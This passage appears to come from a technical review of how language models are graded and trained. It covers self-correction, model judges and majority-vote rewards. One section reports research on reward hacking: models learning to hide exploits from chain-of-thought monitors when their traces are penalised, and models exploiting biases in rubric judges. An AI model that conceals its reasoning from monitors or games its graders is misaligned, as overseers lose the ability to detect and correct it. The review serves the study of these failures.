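Controllability depends more on later training. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase it. Controllability also differs between developers. According to Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist.

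OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect, and they measure only what a model can do. The hint experiments show that a model able to reason without writing can still write its reasoning down. OpenAI nevertheless expects traces to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

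### How grading a trace can make it less informative

Developers can also make traces less informative by accident. Suppose a model writing code can pass the tests either by solving the task or by exploiting a gap in the tests. To discourage the exploit, its developers have a monitor read the trace and subtract 1 from the reward whenever the trace discusses it. The table shows a group of four attempts, with advantages calculated by the formula developers use with answer keys.

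| Attempt | Reward from tests alone | Advantage | Reward with the penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits the gap and discusses it | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Exploits the gap without mentioning it | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Tries to solve the task and fails | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Tries to solve the task and fails | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The penalty removes the reward for discussing the exploit but strengthens the reward for using it silently. A genuine solution would also earn 1, so the penalty can push a model towards real work too. Whether silent exploitation or real work increases depends largely on how often the model already does each.

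In earlier OpenAI experiments, reasoning models often stated an intention to cheat plainly in their traces, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and another model could flag them. Under strong supervision of the traces, models could learn to hide the intention and keep cheating. Researchers from several leading laboratories and other institutions therefore called readable traces a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025).

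In October 2026, Google described a case of its own in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes there. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with it became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

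If the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The drop in telltale words therefore greatly overstates the drop in hacks the model mentioned, and anyone who tracked only those words would have seen a large improvement while hacking increased.

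Google compared this with a similar run in which the traces were no longer visible to the grader. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But it was a small run and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

OpenAI has had similar accidents with released models. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company graded the reasoning trace in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, against its own policy. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability from this small amount of grading, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough grading would cause a clear loss, and has kept its policy.

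This complicates training on process checks, which also grade traces. Penalizing flawed positives, for instance, could teach a model to write a sound derivation for an answer it reached some other way, and a judge that reads only the text would score that as an improvement.

The effect depends on what the grade rewards. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a reward for traces that are as informative as possible about the model's output, whether the output is good or bad. Leaving out a hack makes a trace less informative, so this reward discourages the omission that a penalty on hacking words encourages. The researchers deliberately made some models' traces less informative, including by training against a monitor, and then used the reward to restore much of what was lost. The reward also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models whose traces had not been degraded, on three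 safety benchmarks.

A trace can be informative about the output without having caused it. For example, if a model begins its trace by stating a memorised answer, a reader can predict the output perfectly, whatever reasoning follows.

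## Models checking their own answers and each other's

When nobody has an answer key, the cheapest grader is the model that wrote the answer. Developers use model grading in two kinds of loop. In a *self-correction loop*, the model answers, criticises its answer and revises it, repeating until it approves an answer or reaches a limit. In a *selection loop*, the model writes several answers to the same problem, the same model or a different one rates them, and the system returns the highest-rated answer.

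The Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24, gives a simple example of self-correction. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, a model might answer 1 + 1 + 4 + 6, work out in its critique that this makes 12, and revise the answer to 1 × 1 × 4 × 6. Self-correction helps only if the model can tell right answers from wrong ones and its revisions are better than the original answers.

### GPT-4 and a perfect checker

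Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested these parts separately on GPT-4, a 2023 model not trained to reason at length. They gave it 100 problems of each of four kinds. The first was the Game of 24. In graph colouring, the model assigns colours to points so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld disguises the ordinary words in the same planning problems. A program can check answers to all four kinds without error, so the researchers could replace GPT-4's verdicts with the program's. Each loop ran for up to 15 rounds.

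| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no check | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 criticises and revises its answer | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Program reports only that the answer is wrong | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Program points out the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts, until the program accepts one | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
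| Up to 25 fresh attempts, until the program accepts one | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Most common of 15 answers, no check | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Self-critique hurt performance most in graph colouring, where GPT-4 rejected 95.8% of correct answers. In a test on 500 colourings, its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, but rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time. Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a useless one, was −0.02. *J* was also close to zero in Mystery Blocksworld. Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld, where *J* was 0.66. *J* was just as high in the Game of 24, but the score fell from 5% to 3%, or by only two problems.

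GPT-4's criticisms were often wrong in their details too. In graph colouring it cited links that did not exist, and in the Game of 24 it sometimes worked out that an expression equals 24 and still rejected it.

The researchers then varied how much detail the criticism contained. With the perfect checker, telling GPT-4 only that its answer was wrong worked about as well as pointing out the first error, except in Blocksworld. Listing every error was no better than pointing out one. Next they removed the criticism and all record of earlier attempts, and repeated the original question until the checker accepted an answer. This kept most of the improvement, and because the prompts stayed short, they could run 25 attempts, which worked even better. Taking the most common answer without any check brought almost no improvement.

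Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from making enough guesses and having a reliable checker. Their Blocksworld results fit this less well and show that accurate criticism can help a model that is able to use it. Pointing out the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%.

Other researchers were reaching similar conclusions. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models often fail to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside feedback. In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues argued that the literature had overstated self-correction by using impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues point out in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) that some reported gains depended on having the correct answers. A procedure that uses an answer key to revise only the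 wrong answers never changes a right one, so it is almost certain to raise the score.

### What newer models gain from revising

Without a key, revision can spoil right answers as well as repair wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils. Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

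$$\Delta=(1-a)R-aH$$

Revision therefore helps only if *a* is below *R*/(*R* + *H*). Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, went from 17.4% to 43.0% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K by correcting 35.0% of its wrong answers (*R*) and spoiling 19.1% of its right ones (*H*). If a model with the same two rates started at 90%, revision would lower its score to about 76%. At that starting point, spoiling about 4% of the right answers is enough to cancel the benefit of correcting 35% of the wrong ones. Llama's first score is so low for such easy problems that some of its gain may come from a second attempt at solving them rather than from finding mistakes.

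Zhang tested 29 open models. Having them revise every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and for 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started at 92.5% on GSM8K, corrected 27 answers and changed 31 from right to wrong, although a length limit cut off much of its reasoning. On BoolQ, all five wordings of the request that Zhang tried lowered average accuracy, and the more forceful ones made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

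Stav and colleagues found larger benefits in five newer models, but mainly on satisfiability problems (SAT), in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. On the multiple-choice part of a hard reasoning benchmark called BBEH, Haiku fell from 35.0% to 34.5% and Gemini rose from 84.0% to 85.1%. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Haiku got 11% of those questions right at first. On revision it got more than three quarters of these wrong and a slightly larger number of others right, which looks more like guessing again than correcting. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a fresh attempt, so they can't say how much of any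 gain came from the critique.

A reasoning model may gain little from being asked to check its work because it has already done so. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". The phrases appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is a crude measure, since a model can write "wait" and then check nothing. But the counts are consistent with the finding that verifying their own answers helped the older models somewhat and the reasoning models hardly at all.

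Recent models can also be fairly good graders. Naik and colleagues had 2026 models judge mathematical proofs and measured their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on correct proofs and on incorrect ones). It ranged from 76.6% for a small Qwen model (*J* = 0.53) to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (*J* = 0.75). The scores depended heavily on the instructions, and one prompt cut GPT-5.2's by 27.3%. GPT-4's failures therefore don't show what a current model can do. However, the strongest model in the revision experiments, Gemini 3 Pro, dates from late 2025, and its results leave little room to measure improvement on the tasks where revision works best.

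### Conditions that make self-checking useful

Self-checking works well on SAT because the check is much simpler than the search. A model that has proposed values for the variables only needs to go through the formula one clause at a time, and it need not repeat a mistake it made while searching. By contrast, a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia is likely to approve "Sydney" for the same reason it wrote it. Across the tasks in BBEH, the average gain from revision tended to be larger on tasks whose answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65), though Stav and colleagues used two language models to rate how easy the checking was. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more with sudoku, SAT and school mathematics than with factual questions.

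Sampling a model again helps when its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), small models solved each problem four times. On a set of GSM8K problems, an answer that appeared once in four attempts was right 9.7% of the time, one that appeared twice 51.1%, and one that appeared three times 77.8%. Agreement between attempts is evidence that an answer is right, and measuring it requires nothing beyond the attempts themselves. It is weaker evidence on problems where a model repeats its mistake. On JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance exam questions, 46.2% of the answers on which all four attempts agreed were wrong.

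With tools, a model can check its work against something it did not write. A coding agent can run its program, and a model answering a factual question can look up the source. The model still has to use the tool and interpret the result. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) proposes measuring how often agents that work through a computer's command line start a check, how often the check detects a wrong solution, and how often the agents then fix it. These rates multiply, so if an agent checks 80% of its wrong solutions, detects the error in 70% of those and fixes 60% of the errors it detects, it repairs only about a third of its wrong solutions.

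Confidence can help a system decide which answers to revise. A model's confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If *R* and *H* were the same for every question, it would be best to revise whenever confidence is below *R*/(*R* + *H*), which is about 65% at Llama's rates. In practice the rates vary, because a model may have low confidence in an answer and still be unable to improve it.

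Zhang trained simple classifiers to decide when a model should revise its answer, using the model's confidence and other features of its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. Selective revision can also miss large gains. On a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every classifier was tested on questions absent from its training data.

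### Checks by a different model

Agrawal and colleagues also compared a model's checks on its own work with checks by another model. When a small model (4 to 12 billion parameters) gave different answers across its four attempts at a problem, they asked a checker to identify a sound solution. The checker was either the model that had written the solutions or gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning model. The instructions, the solutions and the rule for turning verdicts into a choice were the same for both checkers.

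| How the system chose an answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of four answers | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Solver checks its own solutions | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b checks them with the same form | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b judges them freely | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Best possible choice from the four | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The form required the checker to quote the facts that each solution relied on and mark whether the solution had used them correctly. Agrawal and colleagues intended the form as their main contribution, but the larger model chose better without it. The form didn't make the solvers good checkers either. In one problem, a girl earns $4 each time she mows the lawn after the first four times. The solver quoted this condition exactly, then approved a solution that counted $4 for every mowing.

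Agrawal and colleagues explain the solvers' failure with a ratio, Λ:

$$\Lambda=\frac{P(\text{approval}\mid\text{right answer})}{P(\text{approval}\mid\text{wrong answer})}$$

On GSM8K, the odds of being right are about 3.5 to 1 for an answer with three votes and about 1 to 9 for an answer with one. To justify choosing the single-vote answer, a checker's approval has to be about 32 times as likely for right answers as for wrong ones. This ratio, Λ, was only 1.6 when the solvers checked their own solutions, which was too low to overturn any majority. The larger model's Λ was 47.5, high enough to justify choosing one vote over three.

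This experiment doesn't show that independence made the difference, because the checker was at least ten times the solvers' size, came from another developer, and had training in reasoning that they lacked. Agrawal and colleagues also did not test how well gpt-oss-120b solves the problems itself. If it had beaten every method in the table, there would be little reason to have it choose among a weaker model's answers.

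Lu and colleagues varied the relationship between solver and checker much more widely. They tested 37 open models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of problems. A model checked its own solutions, those of other models in its family (for example, a large Qwen3 model checking a small one) and those of models from other families. The researchers measured *verifier gain*, which estimates how much accuracy improves if the solver keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. If *a* is the solver's accuracy, *t* the share of right answers that the checker accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

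$$\text{gain}=\frac{at}{at+(1-a)f}-a$$

The fraction is the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a solver gets 600 of 1,000 answers right. A lenient checker accepts 570 of the right answers and 240 of the wrong ones, and a strict checker accepts 370 right and 40 wrong. Both give the correct verdict 730 times. But 70% of the answers the lenient checker accepts are right, a gain of 10 points over the solver's 60%, compared with 90% for the strict checker, a gain of 30. To test the measure, the researchers ran the retrying procedure with 144 pairs of solver and checker. The measured improvement followed the prediction more closely with ten attempts than with three.

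Self-checking gave the smallest gains, checking within a model family gave somewhat larger ones, and checking across families gave the largest. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. In both Qwen families that the researchers could compare before and after reasoning training, the training reduced the gain from self-checking and increased the gain from checking other families. The more a solver's text resembled the checker's own solutions, the more wrong answers the checker accepted.

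Part of the difference comes from how the comparison works. The figures for other families average over many solvers, so a strong checker mostly checks the work of weaker models, whose mistakes are easier for it to catch. When it checks itself, it can only find mistakes it has just made. A fairer test would use solvers of equal ability.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) comes closer to one, using questions about medical images. It considers only wrong answers and adjusts for how lenient each checker is in general and how convincing each solver's errors are. All six checkers were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than another model's, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At these ratios, a checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

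### Self-preference

A model may accept its own mistake because it misreads the problem in the same way twice, or because it favours its own writing. The second tendency, called *self-preference*, also affects tasks with no single right answer, such as choosing the better of two essays. Counting how often a model prefers its own work isn't enough to detect self-preference, because a strong model's work may be better. If a question has a known answer, researchers can limit the comparison to pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong. For open-ended questions, they need another measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the verdicts of other models, so its results depend on how well those models judge.

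Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for pairs of answers that were about equally good:

1. Twenty models answered the same 100 requests, most of them for a piece of text, some information or an explanation.
2. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.
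3. Each of the twenty models compared its own answer with equally good ones from others. It saw each pair twice, in both orders, because judges often favour whichever answer comes first. The researchers recorded ρ, the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times.
4. As a baseline, the model compared pairs of other models' answers. For each pair the researchers designated one answer as the target and recorded ρ₀, the share of pairs in which the model chose the target both times.

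Self-preference is the difference:

$$\beta=\rho-\rho_0$$

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest β, at 0.307, because it chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229, so it favoured other models' answers. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. The values for seven of the models mean little, because those models could not reliably recognise the better answer even when the difference in quality was large. Of the other thirteen, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. Answer quality did not predict β, so the model that writes the best answers is not necessarily a fair judge.

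The weak point is how equal quality is measured. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the margin that counts as equal. Three human experts also grouped answers of similar quality, and on deliberately close cases their groupings matched the scores for 79.8% of pairs. Some pairs counted as equal must therefore contain a better answer, which a judge could prefer for good reason.

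Subtracting the baseline in Yang and colleagues' formula doesn't remove a judge's general preference for a certain style or length, although they say it does. Each answer in a baseline pair serves as the target equally often, so ρ₀ cannot exceed 50% however strongly a judge prefers long answers. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will choose its own far more often than that. A positive β can therefore mean that a model favours the style it writes in, whoever the author is. This would inflate the model's position in a ranking just as a preference for its own answers would, but the distinction matters more for finding a remedy, because a model with a preference for style would also favour any rival that wrote the same way.

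The researchers had four models choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced the bias in all four, with β falling by 31.5% on average. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before choosing did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes made it slightly worse.

### Correlated errors and effective votes

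Using several judges and taking a vote adds little reliability when the judges' errors are correlated, because the extra votes mostly repeat the first.

A formula from survey statistics measures how much repetition there is. Suppose each of *n* judges makes errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *r*. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

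For *m* independent judges it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

The panel is worth all *n* judges when *r* = 0 and one judge when *r* = 1. Nine judges are worth two independent ones when *r* is about 0.44.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with their most common label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the panel worth 2.18 votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the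 correlation was 0.44 and the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94% of the sentence pairs. The panel was right on 72.0%, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. On RewardBench the best member beat the panel, by 95.5% to 92.7%, although identifying the best judge requires knowing the right answers. Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 of the sentence pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. More sophisticated vote weighting barely helped, and having the models write out their reasoning increased the correlation to 0.456.

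Ambiguity in the sentence pairs may explain some of the correlation between the models' errors, but it can't explain all of it. Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, so models that shared a defensible minority reading would count as making the same error. But the correlation was higher on RewardBench, which has definite answers. On the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. By the same formula, ten people labelling the full set were worth about 5.8.

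Choosing judges from different companies helped less than Lu and colleagues' results might suggest. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. The two studies are compatible because a checker from another family can catch mistakes that the solver would miss in its own work and still share many mistakes with other checkers. Models also share weaknesses unrelated to the question's difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that model judges can be led to approve empty answers. Every model that Sun and colleagues tested showed some degree of *answer confirmation bias*, the tendency to accept bad reasoning that ends in the right answer.

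At a correlation of 0.391 between judges, doubling Kohli's panel from nine to 18 would raise its value only from 2.18 independent votes to 2.35, and no panel, however large, could exceed 2.6. Halving the correlation would make the original nine judges worth about 3.5 votes. Nobody has shown how to achieve this reduction with language models alone. Kohli suggests using models with different architectures or specialised training, or including people on the panel.

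## Training a model on grades it gives itself

The grades a model gives its own work can also serve as its reward in training. Because the same model grades and answers, each update can change how it does both. Researchers study such rewards because true answers are expensive to collect and may not exist for the hardest problems. The reward can come from agreement among the model's answers, its confidence in its own text, or its judgment of an answer against a list of criteria.

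### Majority vote in place of an answer key

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced a widely used method called test-time reinforcement learning. The model trains on the same questions that make up its test, but without their answers:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. The program picks 32 of the solutions and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the label and 0 to the others.
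4. The training program computes advantages and updates the model, as it would with an answer key.
5. On the next pass, the updated model writes new solutions and votes again, so the labels change along with the model.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 70, and a model makes ten attempts. Two give 84, one gives 70, and the other seven each give a different wrong number, so the majority label is 84.

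| Answer | Attempts | Reward from the vote | Reward from the true answer | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 (wrong) | 2 | 1 | 0 | +2.0 | −0.33 |
| 70 (right) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +3.0 |
| Seven other wrong numbers | 7 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.33 |

The label, 84, is wrong, but seven of the ten rewards are right, because the scattered wrong answers match neither 84 nor the correct answer, 70. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The update still makes 84 more probable and discourages the only correct attempt.

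When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, only 37% of the first labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The rewards were mostly correct because the model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of them. The 92% is less impressive given that the model started at 12.9% accuracy. A checker that rejected every answer would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing.

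Still, the model's accuracy on those problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 4.6% to 10.0%, while Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero. On AMC, an easier competition, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training, so training did more than teach the model to give its usual answer every time. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 points from majority-vote training across seven models, and 21.7 points from a version that gives partial credit for agreement.

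Some of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500 and 36.3% on the middle level. If ability was the main obstacle, it should have scored higher on the easiest level. Training on that level raised its score there to 71.2% and cut its average solution from 2,339 tokens to 624, under a limit of 3,072. The model had probably been failing to finish, or to state its answer in a form the program could read. On the hardest level, its score rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

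### Sharpening and collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain what a majority-vote reward does to a model. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training continued with the same label until it reached the best possible trade-off, the new probability would be

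$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *e*^(1/β), whether or not that answer is right. If that factor is 2, an answer that starts at 30% rises to 46%, then 63%, then 77%, and passes 99% in the eighth round. He et al. call this process *sharpening*, because it concentrates the model on what it already tends to say. Real updates produce only part of this increase, and the proof that the probability approaches 1 assumes that the majority answer never changes and becomes more likely at every step.

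More votes don't solve the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong label. A small sample of attempts may miss the model's most common answer by chance, or that answer may be wrong. More attempts fix only the first cause. In He and colleagues' experiments, runs with 16 or 32 attempts per problem collapsed within about 220 steps, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable through a full pass over the data.

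To observe sharpening, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. The correctness of its most likely answer changed in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether or not it was right. But training on one problem can help with another. When they trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, the model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC. This fits the idea that part of the benefit comes from general habits, such as finishing a solution.

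The benefit does not last on large collections of problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems. At first, rewards based on majority vote worked at least as well as rewards based on true answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. In one run, according to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps. Tuning only delayed the collapse, which came at around 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for the 600 steps tested, while training on 512 or more collapsed. He et al. suspect that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else.

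*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) points out that a model can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question, because it then always agrees with itself. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that did nearly this, putting "0" in the answer box after correct reasoning steps. This is the reverse of a flawed positive, since the reasoning was sound but the answer was wrong.

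Average accuracy can also hide damage that occurs before any collapse. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how correct answers disappear from the vote. Gupta and Joshi report from this work that three models together lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%. The models' average accuracy still held steady or rose, presumably because they became more consistent on problems they could already solve.

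### Rewarding confidence

A confidence reward needs no vote, because the training program can compute it from the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. Two versions for a solution *y* of *T* tokens are

$$r_{\text{product}}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad r_{\text{average}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The product favours short answers, as it does with step scores, and He and colleagues found that models trained on it became confident and far too brief. The average removes the penalty for length but rewards predictable text. Repetition is the easiest text to predict, so models padded their solutions with repeated phrases. A third version, *self-certainty*, measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token equal probability. Training with it degraded more slowly, as did training with majority voting.

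### Verdicts and rubrics

A model can also grade its answers by checking them. He and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 but with varying targets. The model proposed an expression, then followed a prompt to check that it used the right numbers and reached the target. Around training step 200, the verdicts became less accurate because the model found wrong expressions that its check accepted. Their accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept rising. A model trained to follow instructions went from about 60% to over 80%. A base model without that training succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

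He and colleagues class this as an external reward, although the verdict comes from the model. It differs from a vote because the check is simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on how often the model gives an answer. A short program could do the same check without error, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that no program can check.

For such work, developers often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria with weights. If *v*ₖ is 1 when the judge decides that an answer meets criterion *k* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ₖ is the criterion's weight, a simple rubric reward is

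$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric for the legal memo on keeping customers' records might give one point for naming the statute, one for quoting it accurately and two for explaining what "records" covers. A memo that misquotes the statute but does the rest deserves 3/4. A judge that misses the misquotation would give it 4/4, and a better judge would correct this. But a memo that meets all three criteria and overlooks an exception in another law would get 4/4 even from a perfect judge, because the rubric has no points for exceptions, and someone would have to rewrite it to fix that.

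Studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey show both faults, mostly with a separate model as the judge. A weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical rubrics and 19.8% on science rubrics, as measured against a panel of stronger models. During training with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. This trend did not appear with a strong judge. But when other models compared the results without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Those comparisons are also model judgments, so they suggest that the rubric was bad but don't prove it.

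Models trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, while models trained on rubrics written without them scored 32.0. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and the models in training learned to exploit six of them within 68 to 478 steps.

### How much a few outside checks restore

If wrong labels cause the collapse, a limited number of true answers might prevent it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first confirmed the cause by removing the wrong majority labels, which stabilised training. They then developed a method that needs true answers to only 20% of the problems. One small classifier predicts which majority labels are reliable, and the method keeps those. For the other problems, a second classifier predicts how much a true answer would change the advantages. The method obtains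 true answers where the predicted change is largest and discards the remaining problems.

The table gives average accuracy on six sets of competition mathematics for three Qwen3 base models.

| Training signal | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority vote | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Majority vote, with true answers for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
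| Wang and colleagues' method, with true answers for 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

The targeted method closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between voting and full labels, while labeling problems at random closed almost none of it. Wang and colleagues also tried an ideal selector that knew which true answers would change the advantages most, but kept the majority-vote label on every other problem. It did worse than their method on all three models, so discarding doubtful votes seems to matter at least as much as choosing the best problems to label.

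*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains models without using true answers. It sends each majority answer to a system built on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. If the system confirms the answer, the attempts that gave it earn a reward. If not, the training program slightly penalises the majority and favours the more popular of the other answers. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks with this method, 35.56 with true answers and 32.64 with plain voting. Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.90 with either the proof check or true answers, and Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better with the proof check than with true answers. Only 84.5% of the answers the checking system accepted were right.

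One of their comparisons casts doubt on how precise these differences are. It rewards the majority answer whether or not the proof check succeeds. By the paper's formula, that is plain majority voting, so the two should score about the same. But this version scored 28.26 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 4.4 points below the plain-voting run, and was 7.3 points lower on Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that rewarding unverified majorities is harmful. A likelier explanation is chance variation in when a run collapses, or an unreported difference in the set-up. Either effect would be larger than the 2.8 points that separate the proof check from plain voting on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

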